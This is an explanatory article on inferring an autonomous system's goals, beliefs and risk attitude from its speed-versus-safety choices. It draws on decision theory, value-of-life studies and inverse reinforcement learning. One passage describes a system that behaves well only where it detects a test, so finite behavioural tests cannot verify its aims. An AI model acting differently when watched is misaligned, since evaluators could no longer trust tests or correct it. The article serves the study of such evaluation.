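# Inferring an autonomous agent's goals from the risks it takes

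## What can a risky choice reveal about a system's goals?

Goal inference means trying to work out an agent's goals by watching what it does. People do this with one another constantly. Developers, regulators, crash investigators and researchers, all called "evaluators" here, now also do it with machines, mainly self-driving cars and software agents that run on language models.

Symbolic AI, a tradition older than today's machine learning, produced agents that derived each decision from explicitly coded beliefs, desires and intentions. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) note in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* that one can read such an agent's intentions in its code. A system that learned its behaviour from data has no explicitly coded intentions, so the obvious evidence of its goals is what it does. However, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026)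 report in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to agents. Choices between a safer action and a riskier one look like the most telling behavioural evidence, but they are easy to misread.

### One car, five explanations

Suppose a driverless car comes down a narrow residential street at 30 km/h. A tall van at the kerb hides the space in front of it from the car's sensors, and a child might be standing there, about to step out. The car could slow to a crawl until its sensors have a clear view past the van. Instead, it keeps its speed, and no child appears.

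*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) treats almost the same situation as an engineering problem, and observes that even prudent human drivers do not usually drive extremely slowly past spaces they cannot see into. Sometimes a child does step out. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph struck a nine-year-old who crossed between queuing vehicles near a Californian school. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

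The most obvious explanation for why the car did not slow down in the street with the van is that the car gives little weight to harm. An agent's harm weight is how much of some other good, here travel time, it would give up to prevent one unit of harm. A car with a low harm weight will not give up ten seconds to remove a small chance of hitting a child.

However, a car with a high harm weight would do the same thing if it put the chance of a child being there near zero. That probability is the car's belief, which may be wrong. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) describes a simulation in which another vehicle blocked the car's view of a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The baseline controller made no allowance for a person it could not detect, so the car went back up to speed and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The fault was in what the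 controller anticipated, though a bystander might well have called the car callous.

The car may instead tolerate risk. An agent's risk attitude is how it values an uncertain prospect compared with the prospect's average outcome. Two cars can treat an injury that is certain to happen as equally bad but differ on a one-in-ten-thousand chance of one. A risk-neutral car treats that chance as exactly one ten-thousandth as bad as the injury itself, a risk-averse car treats it as worse than that, and a risk-seeking car treats it as less bad. A risk-seeking car could therefore hold its speed beside the van but still brake as hard as any other car for a child in plain view.

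The car may also have followed a fixed rule, such as "hold the posted limit unless the sensors report an obstacle", without weighing anything. The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls the way people predict such devices the design stance. They assume that an alarm clock will do what its maker built it to do, and need no view about what the clock wants. Rules can produce caution as easily as recklessness. The car that Graubohm and colleagues simulate computes a maximum speed from its distance to the hidden space, its reaction time, its braking power and an assumed walking speed for the pedestrian, and never exceeds it. Other engineers, whose work they survey, have the car estimate the probability that somebody is there. An observer on the pavement could find the two designs hard to tell apart. With a fixed rule, the developers traded safety against time in advance, for a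 whole fleet.

Finally, the car may have lacked the skill. Perhaps it never recognized the van as something a child could stand behind, or recognized this too late to respond. Arghal and colleagues describe this as a standing problem when inferring goals from performance, since an agent that consistently fails may have the goal but lack the capability. In their own experiment, they instructed a language-model agent to walk to a marked square on text-based grids, from 7 by 7 up to 15 by 15 cells, and compared each step with the best available one. The instruction stayed the same, but the share of optimal steps fell steadily as the grids got larger and had more walls.

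Several of these can be true of the same car. For example, a developer might write a fixed rule based on a mistaken belief about how often children run into the road, and the rule might then fail when the sensors misread a van.

### The terms of the problem

Most of the research describes the scene in the same formal terms. A system's policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what it perceives to what it does. One entry in the car's policy is roughly that if a van is ahead on the right, the lane is clear and the car is travelling at 30 km/h, it holds its speed. The evaluator sees the car act on a few such entries and wants to know why the policy contains them.

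A system's goals are what its choices tend to bring about or prevent, such as arriving quickly or keeping pedestrians unhurt. People dispute whether a goal is also something inside the system. Utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for the agent, which lets us compare uncertain options. For a self-driving car, "arrive ten seconds late, nobody hurt" has one utility and "arrive on time, child injured" has another, and the car's beliefs determine how much each number counts towards the value of holding speed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) define a belief as a probabilistic statement derived from the agent's internal model of the world. They use this model as a mathematical description of the agent's behaviour and make no claim about how the agent actually works. The same caution applies to saying that a car "believes"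 or "wants" something.

The usual model for such choices is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use it to model a car that hits a pedestrian. Each state records such things as the positions and speeds of the car and pedestrian and the condition of the road, and a policy is a function that picks one action for each state. Their states include whatever information the agent has when it decides. In the parked-van scene, the car has no information about a child behind the van, so P represents the danger: if the car holds its speed, there is some small probability that the next state has a child in the lane. The car's belief about that probability may differ from the true value, which is a fact about the street.

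A reward function assigns a score to each step, and the evaluator models the agent as seeking a high total. A reward function for the car might subtract one point for every second of travel and a hundred thousand for a collision, and the ratio between these penalties is the harm weight. An engineer uses a reward function to compute a policy. The evaluator works in reverse, inferring the reward function from partial observations of the policy without knowing the agent's beliefs or risk attitude.

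### Why risk is informative

Much of a car's behavior is useless for inferring its goals. Graubohm and colleagues point out that their speed rule has no effect, or only a brief and insignificant one, where the lane runs well clear of parked vehicles. A car built to avoid harm and a car indifferent to harm drive the same way on such a road, because avoiding harm there requires no sacrifice. Observing them there for longer would not help tell them apart.

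Caution reveals more about a system's goals when it slows the system down. In one simulation, the same engineers sent a car down a narrow street past three large recreational vehicles, with a gap of only 32.5 cm. A car that ignored the hidden spaces covered the stretch in 16.8 seconds. A car that followed the speed rule, assuming a pedestrian at walking pace, a one-second reaction time and firm braking, took 29.1 seconds and went slower than walking speed beside each vehicle. An indifferent car has no reason to take the extra 12.3 seconds, so a car that takes them gives an evaluator evidence that it isn't indifferent, which its driving on the open road could not provide.

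*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) shows how suddenly the difference can appear. Two motion planners, the programs that choose a car's path and speed, drove down a simulated street where a pedestrian would walk out from between two parked cars. For the first six seconds their plans were similar. Then the planner that kept track of hidden space stopped briefly and let the pedestrian cross. The other was still moving at its initial speed when it detected the pedestrian five metres ahead, and it got past with 0.3 metres to spare.

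So risky situations can reveal differences between policies, but they don't necessarily reveal the reasons for those differences. Caution, like recklessness, can result from an agent's beliefs as well as its goals. When Graubohm and colleagues ran their street scenario a third time with extremely pessimistic assumptions (slow reactions, black ice, pedestrians who sprint), the trip took 76.0 seconds. The rule's purpose was still to let the car stop before it hits anyone. All of the extra 46.9 seconds came from different assumptions about people and brakes. An evaluator who concluded that the slowest car gave the most weight to children's safety would have mistaken a belief for a goal.

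Economists had met this difficulty long before. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed what became known as revealed preference, which defines preferences by choices and drops all reference to mental states. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts how Houthakker in 1950 completed the list of conditions under which a person's choices match the maximising of some utility function, and how Afriat in 1967 showed how to construct such a function from a finite set of choices. Economists kept these tools but have largely not adopted the definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One objection is that choices also depend on beliefs, as they do in the car's case. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi in the mistaken belief that it is avocado, anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will get Sam's next meal wrong. Dennett's intentional stance is a method for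 predicting behaviour. One treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to desire given its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The method works on people, chess computers and, more modestly, thermostats. It presumes that an agent believes the relevant truths its experience has made available, so a false belief always needs a special explanation. Applied to the car, that presumption favours the conclusion that it has low concern for harm, until someone can explain how it came to misjudge the danger.

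### What the evaluator wants the answer for

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If they only want to predict the car's speed at the next van on a similar street, that is fairly easy. All five explanations imply the same speed, so the evaluator can rely on a record of past drives without choosing among them.

Bellot and colleagues prove that even an evaluator with very favourable information can be unable to predict a system's choices when conditions change. Their example is a medical system that picks one of two treatments. The evaluator knows what the system is trying to maximise, knows that it chooses whatever its own model rates best, and has complete statistics on how each treatment is associated with blood pressure and recovery. Then the patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models fit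 all the earlier statistics equally well. In one, treatment 1 now succeeds for four patients in five and treatment 0 for one in five; in the other, treatment 0 succeeds for four in five and treatment 1 for two in five. The evaluator therefore cannot tell which treatment the system will choose. In other cases the data do rule out an option, which is valuable if that option is the dangerous one. But if the evaluator does not know the system's real utility and can assume nothing about how it relates to anything observed, past behaviour places no limit on what the system will prefer in new conditions.

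Assigning responsibility for harm depends on why the system took the risk, so a forecast of its behavior is not enough. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, notes that intent changes how culpable an actor is for many kinds of wrong. An algorithm is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime, but whether it intended the harm may still bear on its owner's complicity. Criminal law distinguishes between acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently, but *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) points out that nobody has settled what such a mental state would be in a model. The five explanations suggest where the lines might fall. A car that passed the van with an accurate estimate of the danger and a low harm weight looks something like a reckless driver. If the estimate was wrong and ordinary testing would have corrected it, the case looks more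 like negligence by the developer.

To tell these apart, an investigator has to ask counterfactual queries, which are questions about what the system would have done had the situation been different. For a collision with a pedestrian, Cano Córdoba and colleagues ask, for example, what would have happened if the car had driven slower, the pedestrian had been visible earlier, or the road had been in another condition. A recording of the crash can't answer these questions, so their method requires the car's policy and a model of the street to run it in. Even then the result may be inconclusive, because if nothing the car could have done would have changed the outcome much, its choice is almost no evidence of intention either way. The amount of evidence needed also depends on the standard of proof in each proceeding, so *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) leaves the thresholds adjustable.

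An inquiry into responsibility can focus on one event and its near variations, but certifying that a car has a goal such as avoiding harm requires a claim about every situation it may ever meet. The evaluator must also rule out every other aim that would have produced the same record so far. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) defines a hypothesis about a system's aims as verifiable under a set of tests only if no rival hypothesis would yield the same distribution of observations. He proves that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot meet this requirement when the system may respond to signs that it is being tested, given certain assumptions about how flexible its policy is and how much the evaluator can observe. Passing the tests narrows the possible aims to a class but does not identify which one the system has. A car that slows for every van on the proving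 ground may avoid harm everywhere, or may slow only where the street looks like a proving ground. Santos-Grueiro accepts that testing finds real failures and puts bounds on behaviour within the conditions tested, but he argues that an evaluator would need information beyond the system's inputs and outputs to narrow the class further.

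## What does a single trade-off between speed and safety prove?

Suppose the stretch of street beside the space hidden by the parked van is 60 metres long, and the car can cover it at 40 km/h or 20 km/h. The faster pass takes 5.4 seconds and the slower one 10.8, so keeping speed saves 5.4 seconds. Suppose also that a child steps out once in every million passes, and that the car then causes a serious injury in 50% of cases at 40 km/h and 5% at 20 km/h. The faster pass therefore adds a 0.45 in a million risk of serious injury.

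The car keeps its speed. If it is risk-neutral and its beliefs match these figures, saving 5.4 seconds must matter more to it than avoiding a 4.5-in-ten-million chance of a serious injury. Dividing the delay by the risk shows that it treats one serious injury as less bad than 12 million seconds of delay, or about 139 days. This is only an upper bound, and a car that gave no weight to injuries would also have kept its speed.

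Now let the car believe that a child steps out only once in 100 million passes. The bound rises a hundredfold, to about 38 years, although the car's behaviour is exactly the same. If it believes instead that a child steps out once in 10,000 passes, the bound falls to about 33 hours. Write H for the harm weight, in seconds of delay per serious injury, and q for the car's belief that a child will step out. The car keeps its speed when

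H × q × 0.45 < 5.4, which is the same as H × q < 12 seconds.

The choice limits the product of belief and harm weight, but neither of them alone. The harm weight that can be inferred also depends on the car's attitude to risk. If the car is risk-seeking and treats so small a risk as only half as bad as its average outcome, its harm weight could be as high as 278 days under the original belief.

If the car crawls past the van instead, the inequality reverses, which shows that H × q is more than 12 seconds. Economists use both kinds of bound. Ashenfelter (2006), in *Measuring the Value of a Statistical Life*, explains that someone who accepts a risk for a known reward gives an upper bound on what safety is worth to them. His example of a lower bound is kidney dialysis, which costs roughly $50,000 for each year of life it provides. In 1972 the United States agreed to fund it for nearly everyone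 who needed it, so the country must have valued a year of life at no less than that.

### Narrowing the bound

An evaluator who controls the street can learn much more than they could from one observation. Suppose there is a traffic light beyond the van, and a car that hurries has to wait at it. By timing the light, the evaluator can reduce the time lost by slowing down from 5.4 seconds to almost nothing, without changing the danger beside the van. Say the car slows down when it would lose 1.8 seconds but keeps its speed when it would lose 2.7. Then H × q is between 4 and 6 seconds. If the car's belief, q, is one in a million, its harm weight, H, is between 46 and 69 days.

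Trials far from this switching point add little information. Ashenfelter makes the same point about safety devices: nearly everyone buys the cheap, effective ones and few people buy the expensive, ineffective ones, so we learn little from either purchase about how a typical person values safety.

The evaluator can also vary the danger. Suppose they park the same van beside a school and find that H × q there is between 40 and 60 seconds. If the harm weight is the same in both places, the car must believe that a child is between 7 and 15 times as likely to step out near the school. Choices can therefore show how the car's beliefs compare from one place to another, but not their overall level, because dividing every belief by 100 and multiplying the harm weight by 100 would leave these choices unchanged. Algorithms that estimate goals from many choices start from the same kind of inequality.

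Independent evidence of the probability the car assigns to somebody being hidden would settle which bound applies. A car designed to estimate that probability might log it. If the logged figure is one in a million, the 139-day bound stands. If it is one in 100 million, the bound is 38 years, and the investigator has also found a serious misjudgement of the danger. Ashenfelter argues that the inference still holds when a person misjudges a risk, provided the investigator knows which estimate the person acted on, though he adds that finding this out may be very difficult. With a car, the investigator would also have to check that the logged probability is the one that controls its speed.

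### Deriving utilities and beliefs from gambles

Decision theorists have worked out exactly when choices are enough to determine what an agent values and believes. In the simplest case, the agent chooses between gambles whose probabilities it knows. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between such gambles meet a few conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising average utility. It must be able to rank all the gambles without going in circles. If it prefers one gamble to another, it must still do so when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. No outcome may be so bad that the agent would refuse any chance of it, however small, whatever it stood to gain.

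The proof also gives a way to measure utility. The evaluator assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. To find the utility of an outcome in between, the evaluator offers the agent a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, then adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For the car, the best outcome is arriving on time with nobody hurt, the worst is a serious injury, and the one in between is arriving 5.4 seconds late. If the car is indifferent when the gamble carries a 4.5-in-ten-million chance of injury, the delay has a utility of 1 minus 0.00000045. Only the choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, and the ratio between the loss from the delay and the loss from the injury doesn't depend on it. An evaluator can state the odds of a gamble to a language model in words, but cannot tell a car the odds that a child is present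 in the same way.

Frank Ramsey had already shown, in an essay published in 1931, how to proceed when nobody can tell the agent the odds. His method starts by looking for a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself and considers exactly as likely as not. An agent who prefers a holiday to a book considers the proposition as likely as not if it is indifferent between "holiday if it is true, book if it is false" and the reverse. The evaluator can use such a proposition like a fair coin to measure the agent's utilities, and then use those utilities to measure its beliefs. Suppose the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a bet that gives A if some event happens and C if it does not. Its degree of belief in the event is then the utility of B minus that of C, divided by the utility of A minus that of C.

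Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 derives both quantities from a single ranking of actions, with no special coin. An action, in Savage's framework, assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If an agent would rather have a prize depend on rain than on snow, it must think rain more likely. As Baccelli (2015) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Savage lists conditions under which the agent ranks every action f by

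the sum, over all states s, of π(s) × u(f(s)),

where π(s) is the agent's probability for state s and u is its utility for the consequence. Savage's own version uses an integral, because it needs infinitely many states. The standard statement of the theorem is that only one π fits the agent's preferences.

This seems to solve the problem of the van. The evaluator could offer the car two bets, one that shortens its trip by ten seconds if a child steps out, and another that shortens it by the same amount if a random-number generator produces a one-in-a-million result. If the car is indifferent between them, it believes the chance of a child stepping out is one in a million, and the evaluator can then infer the weight it gives to harm from how it drives.

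### When the value of an outcome depends on the state

The solution assumes that ten seconds are worth as much to the car when a child has just stepped out as when the street is empty. When this assumption fails, decision theorists call the utility state-dependent. Their standard example, which Baccelli develops at length, is Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon, so his opinion of her chances is worth having, and a decision theorist tries to learn it by offering him bets.

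Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife's operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, but would enjoy money only half as much if she died. He will then bet exactly like a man who gives the operation a two-in-three chance of success and would enjoy money equally in either case. If her death would devastate him so much that money meant nothing to him, he will bet as though failure were impossible. Both patterns satisfy all of Savage's conditions, so the theorist can't detect the mistake from the bets.

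Other reactions do show up in Mr Smith's bets. If grief would make him more cautious with money, which event he seems to think more likely can change with the size of the prize. In Baccelli's example, when the prize is 100, he would rather bet on an event with a one-in-ten chance than on the operation's failure, which he thinks has a one-in-two chance. When the prize is 9, he prefers to bet on the failure. This breaks one of Savage's conditions, so the theorist can at least see that something is wrong.

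A self-driving car could easily resemble the devastated Mr Smith. Sensible developers would want punctuality to stop mattering once a child is in the road. A car built that way would place no value on saving ten seconds in that state, so it would give up nothing for a bet whose only reward is time saved when a child is there. An evaluator using Savage's method would conclude that the car assigns zero probability to a child appearing, and could not set an upper limit on the car's harm weight.

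If one set of probabilities and utilities fits an agent's choices, so do others. For each state, we can multiply the probability by some positive number and divide all the utilities in that state by the same number, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. Every choice stays the same, because expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state. Baccelli points out that Ramsey's method either cannot express this problem or has it too.

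One response is to stop trying to separate probability from utility and use their products, which are enough to predict many choices. That suits an evaluator who only wants a forecast, but not one who has to assign responsibility. Savage instead redescribed the outcomes, so that "$50 and she has died" and "$50 and she has survived" count as different outcomes. Baccelli objects that Mr Smith would then have to rank impossible actions, such as one that delivers "$50 and she has survived" even where the operation fails.

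Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking Mr Smith to compare imaginary lotteries that specify his wife's chance of survival. His answers then don't depend on his own estimate of her chances, and they show what money is worth to him in each state. We can then infer his beliefs from his ordinary bets, except about a state in which money would mean nothing to him. But nobody can offer him such lotteries, so his answers are not choices in the ordinary sense. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs evidence beyond choices. This is a strong argument for examining a car's internal estimates where they exist, since no number of test drives can replace them.

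### What American speed limits seemed to show

Economists have tried the same inference on real roads. The value of a statistical life is the amount of money people will accept for a small extra risk of death, divided by that risk. Someone who takes $50 for an additional one-in-100,000 chance of dying has accepted $5 million per statistical life. This value is a harm weight in dollars. Ashenfelter puts most published estimates between $1 million and $8 million.

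In 1987 the US Congress allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph, and 40 of the 47 states with such roads did. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2002) compares changes in speeds and deaths between states that raised the limit and states that kept it, with complete data for 21 of the states that raised it. The higher limit increased speeds by about 3.5% and fatality rates by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death, worth $1.54 million at the average hourly wage in 1997 prices. As with the car, this is an upper bound, because states that accepted the trade must have valued a life at less. The paper also uses a model to estimate the value itself, which gave generally lower but very imprecise figures.

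Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, needed the change in the law because ordinary traffic data are misleading. When they left the law out of the analysis, they found almost no correlation between speeds and deaths, presumably because people slow down where a road is dangerous. That correlation would have implied a value of about $40,000 per life in one version of the analysis and a negative value in another.

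Even with the law, the estimate is fragile. Ashenfelter's later account gives a bound of $1.6 million using proportional changes in speeds and deaths, and $5.9 million using absolute changes. Separate estimates for the 21 states range from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and only three are statistically significant. The two economists could not rule out that chance alone produced this spread. They also showed that publishing only the three significant results would raise the average estimate from $1.14 million to $2.31 million.

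Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, raises the more basic objection that the original study compares states with very different driving conditions, such as New Jersey and Iowa, and counts only time and deaths. He compared similar roads within western states instead. When deaths were the only harm he counted, the bound was $5.08 million in 2006 prices. It fell to $0.87 million when he added non-fatal accidents, fuel, climate damage and the effects of air pollution on health. For an individual driver, who bears only part of these costs, the bound was $6.02 million.

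The figure that best describes the lawmakers depends on what they knew and whose interests they served. Ashenfelter and Greenstone assume that legislators understood the trade-off and acted for a typical driver, and they cite a widely circulated 1984 report on how speed limits affect speeds and deaths. Van Benthem replies that official documents hardly ever mentioned pollution or its effects on health, and that most of the scientific evidence did not exist in 1987. Legislators who had never heard of these harms did not knowingly accept them, so the $0.87 million bound does not apply to them. As with the car, it is hard to separate what the legislators believed about the harm from how much weight they gave it. Van Benthem also suggests that politicians may have followed voters who wanted to drive faster, in which case the drivers' figure is more relevant.

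The value of time is uncertain too. Van Benthem cites work by Hendrik Wolff, who studied how drivers change their speed when petrol prices change and inferred that they value an hour at 54% of the average wage. Using that rate in the original study would cut the bound from $1.54 million to about $0.83 million.

### How drivers trade safety for progress

Studies of individual drivers produce the same kind of inequality. In *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023) used drone data on traffic to analyse 4,396 encounters at an intersection, a roundabout and a crosswalk. They scored each possible action for safety and for progress, then looked for the weights that would make the driver's actual choice the best one. In their worked example, a driver waiting to turn right faces an oncoming car that is speeding up. Waiting scores 0.5 for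 safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. Waiting is the better choice whenever safety has at least 39% of the total weight, so a driver who waits could be giving safety any weight from 39% to 100%.

Each choice in the data could be explained by some set of weights, so the method is flexible, but no driver's behaviour could have counted against it. The estimated weights clustered near the extremes, which Sarkar and colleagues take to mean drivers tend to attend to either safety or progress rather than a mixture. However, their procedure picks the weight that makes the observed action score highest. In the example, this gives 100% safety for a driver who waits and 0% for one who turns, so the method probably produced much of the clustering. Where the weights differed with speed, faster drivers had lower safety weights, which may reflect less concern for safety or a belief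 that the way was clear.

The researchers also tested a model in which a driver insists on a minimum level of safety and, once an action meets it, considers only progress. The minimum varied less with speed than the weights did, differing significantly in 42% of comparisons, against 72% for the weights. The model also predicted drivers' choices better at the crosswalk, though the weights did better at the intersection and the roundabout.

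A driver of this kind has no single harm weight. It will not go below the minimum to save any amount of time, and once the minimum is met, it will not give up even a second for extra safety. A car that worked this way might keep its speed past the van because a one-in-two-million chance of injury met its minimum. The calculation would still produce a bound of 139 days, even though the car would not be trading delay against injury at any fixed rate.

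## How do algorithms recover a goal and a risk attitude from many choices?

A record of driving contains thousands of choices, and each one affects those that follow. A car that holds its speed past the van reaches the next junction sooner and with less room to brake. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from a whole record of such choices.

### One inequality for every rejected action

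*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form. The only unknown is the agent's reward function R. The evaluator knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, and assumes that the agent's policy is the best possible one for R.

Because actions have delayed effects, the evaluator needs the value of each state, V(s), which is the total reward the agent can expect from s onwards if it keeps following its policy. Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. Taking action a in state s is then worth

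Q(s, a) = the sum, over all next states s′, of P(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)].

If the car held its speed in state s, then Q(s, hold) must be at least as large as Q(s, slow). For each state, the evaluator writes one such inequality for every action the car did not take. Given the policy and the transition probabilities, each V(s) is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so all the inequalities are linear and a standard optimisation program can solve them. The condition for the car by the van, H × q < 12 seconds, is the smallest case, with one state and two actions.

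A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of the inequalities, whatever the agent did, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore designed their algorithm to choose, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the agent's actions much better than the next-best alternatives while keeping the reward values small.

This gives a definite answer, but the tie-breaker partly determines it. If the car holds its speed past the van, the margin in favour of doing so is 5.4 − 0.45 × H × q seconds, which is largest when the harm weight H is zero. If the car slows down, the margin grows with H, up to the largest value the algorithm allows. The estimate therefore goes to one extreme or the other, much as it did when Sarkar and colleagues picked the weights that made each driver's action score highest.

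### From inequalities to likelihoods

Real drivers are inconsistent, and a single lapse can leave the inequalities with no useful solution. In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with probabilities. Their model makes a trajectory τ, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, more likely the more reward it earns:

P(τ | θ) = exp(R_θ(τ)) / the sum of exp(R_θ(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′.

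Here θ stands for the unknown weights in the reward function, such as the penalties for delay and for near misses. The evaluator looks for the θ that makes the recorded trajectories most likely. The algorithm compares averages from the recorded trajectories with those the model predicts. If the car's average distance from pedestrians is greater than predicted, the algorithm raises the penalty for passing close. It keeps adjusting the weights until the averages match.

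Many probability distributions would match those averages. The exponential formula gives the one with maximum entropy, which is the most spread out and so adds the fewest assumptions beyond the averages. The formula also rules out the zero reward, because an agent with no preferences would choose trajectories at random, and a careful driver doesn't.

The formula works well when each action has a certain result. When chance is involved, the 2008 method used an approximation that multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of the chance events in it. This approximation fails badly for rare disasters because it in effect treats the agent as able to choose how chance events turn out. Holding speed past the van almost always ends well, and the trajectories that end well keep their full weight no matter how bad the others are. If the unit of reward is one second of delay, the model predicts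 that the car will hold its speed more than 99% of the time, even if its harm weight is infinite.

A later version, maximum causal entropy, averages over chance events before it applies the exponential. The agent chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / the sum of exp(Q(s, a′)) over all actions a′,

where Q is calculated as before, except that V(s) is now the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

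With this version, an evaluator can get an estimate from many choices, whereas a single choice gave only a bound. Suppose the car estimates the chance of a child (q) at one in a million and has a harm weight (H) of 10 million seconds. The extra risk of holding speed is then equivalent to losing 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 for slowing down, and the formula predicts that the car will hold its speed on 71% of passes. If its harm weight were 20 million seconds, it would hold its speed on only 3%. An evaluator who counts 71 fast passes in 100 can therefore estimate H × q at about 10 seconds.

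The estimate depends on the car's choices varying exactly as the formula describes. If the car's planner makes the same choice on every pass, the most likely harm weight is again zero or as large as the algorithm allows. The evaluator would have to vary the situation to learn more.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a complete, noiseless record of the policy doesn't determine the reward function. The simplest reason is that doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. This doesn't affect the harm weight, which is a ratio between penalties.

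Other changes are harder to spot. Suppose we give the car 50 points for entering the stretch beside the van and take 50 away when it leaves. Someone reading this reward function might conclude that the car likes being near hidden pedestrians, but the bonus and the charge cancel out on every trip, so the best policy is the same. The general rule, called potential shaping, is to choose any function Φ of the state and set

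R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any trajectory, each step adds a Φ term that the next step removes. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding these terms does not change which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities.

A third kind of change matters more for the question of harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that an evaluator can move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the agent's behaviour, provided that the average stays the same. Suppose two cars both put the chance of a child stepping out beside the van at one in a million per pass. The first car loses 20 million points whenever it seriously injures someone. If a child steps out, the chance of such an injury is one in two at 40 km/h and one in 20 at 20 km/h, so the car loses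 an average of 10 points per fast pass and 1 point per slow one. The second car loses no points for injuries, but it loses 10 points for every fast pass and 1 for every slow one. The two cars behave identically on this street, although only the first has the goal of avoiding harm.

Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the usual assumptions about how the agent chooses:

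- If the agent always chooses optimally, and the evaluator knows every optimal action in every state, then any reward function that makes exactly the same actions optimal will fit. This includes all the changes above and many more.
- If the agent follows the maximum causal entropy formula, the rewards that fit differ only by potential shaping and by moving reward between an action's possible results. The same is true of a Boltzmann-rational agent, which also chooses better actions exponentially more often but calculates their values as if it would act optimally afterwards.

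In the second case, the evaluator is assumed to know how noisy the agent's choices are, which removes the ambiguity about the reward's scale. All the rewards that fit the choices then rank every possible policy in that environment the same way, including policies the agent never followed. The evaluator can therefore compare driving policies on one street, but still can't tell whether the car cares about injuries, because the two cars by the van rank all policies the same way.

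The two cars' penalties differ once the danger changes. If children step out ten times as often, the harm-avoiding car's penalty rises to 100 points for a fast pass and 10 for a slow one, while the other car's penalties stay at 10 and 1. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, some pair of previously equivalent rewards can differ in which behavior is optimal. They cite Haoyang Cao and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that combining observations from several environments reduces the ambiguity.

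### Adding the agent's attitude to risk

The methods so far assume that the agent is risk-neutral. Suppose a driver accepts a sure delay of three seconds to avoid a 1% chance of a dented door. A risk-neutral driver would do this only if the dent were at least as bad as a 300-second delay, because a 1% chance of a 300-second delay averages out to three seconds.

Now suppose the driver judges each option by the average of the worst third of its outcomes. For the risky option, the worst third consists of the 1% chance of a dent and another 32.3% in which nothing happens, so the dent accounts for 3% of it. The sure delay still counts as three seconds. This driver would accept the delay to avoid the risk of a dent even if the dent were only as bad as losing 100 seconds.

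A choice between two guaranteed losses can separate the two readings. If the driver must accept either a dent or a delay of 200 seconds, attitude to risk makes no difference because both outcomes are certain. A driver who considers a dent as bad as a 300-second delay will take the delay, and one who considers it as bad as a 100-second delay will take the dent. Taking the dent therefore rules out the risk-neutral reading. Taking the delay doesn't show that the driver is risk-neutral, because a risk-averse driver may also hate dents.

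A mistaken belief can still look like risk aversion. A risk-neutral driver who thinks the chance of a dent is 3%, and for whom a dent is as bad as losing 100 seconds, would make the same choices as the driver who considers only the worst third of outcomes. To tell them apart, the evaluator can attach a gain to the unlikely event, so that each driver has a 1% chance of saving 300 seconds. The worst third of outcomes contains none of this gain, so the risk-averse driver won't give up any time for it. The mistaken driver still thinks the chance is 3% and will give up as much as nine seconds. However, this test only works if the event doesn't change how much the driver values time, so the problem of Mr Smith returns when the event involves a child in the road.

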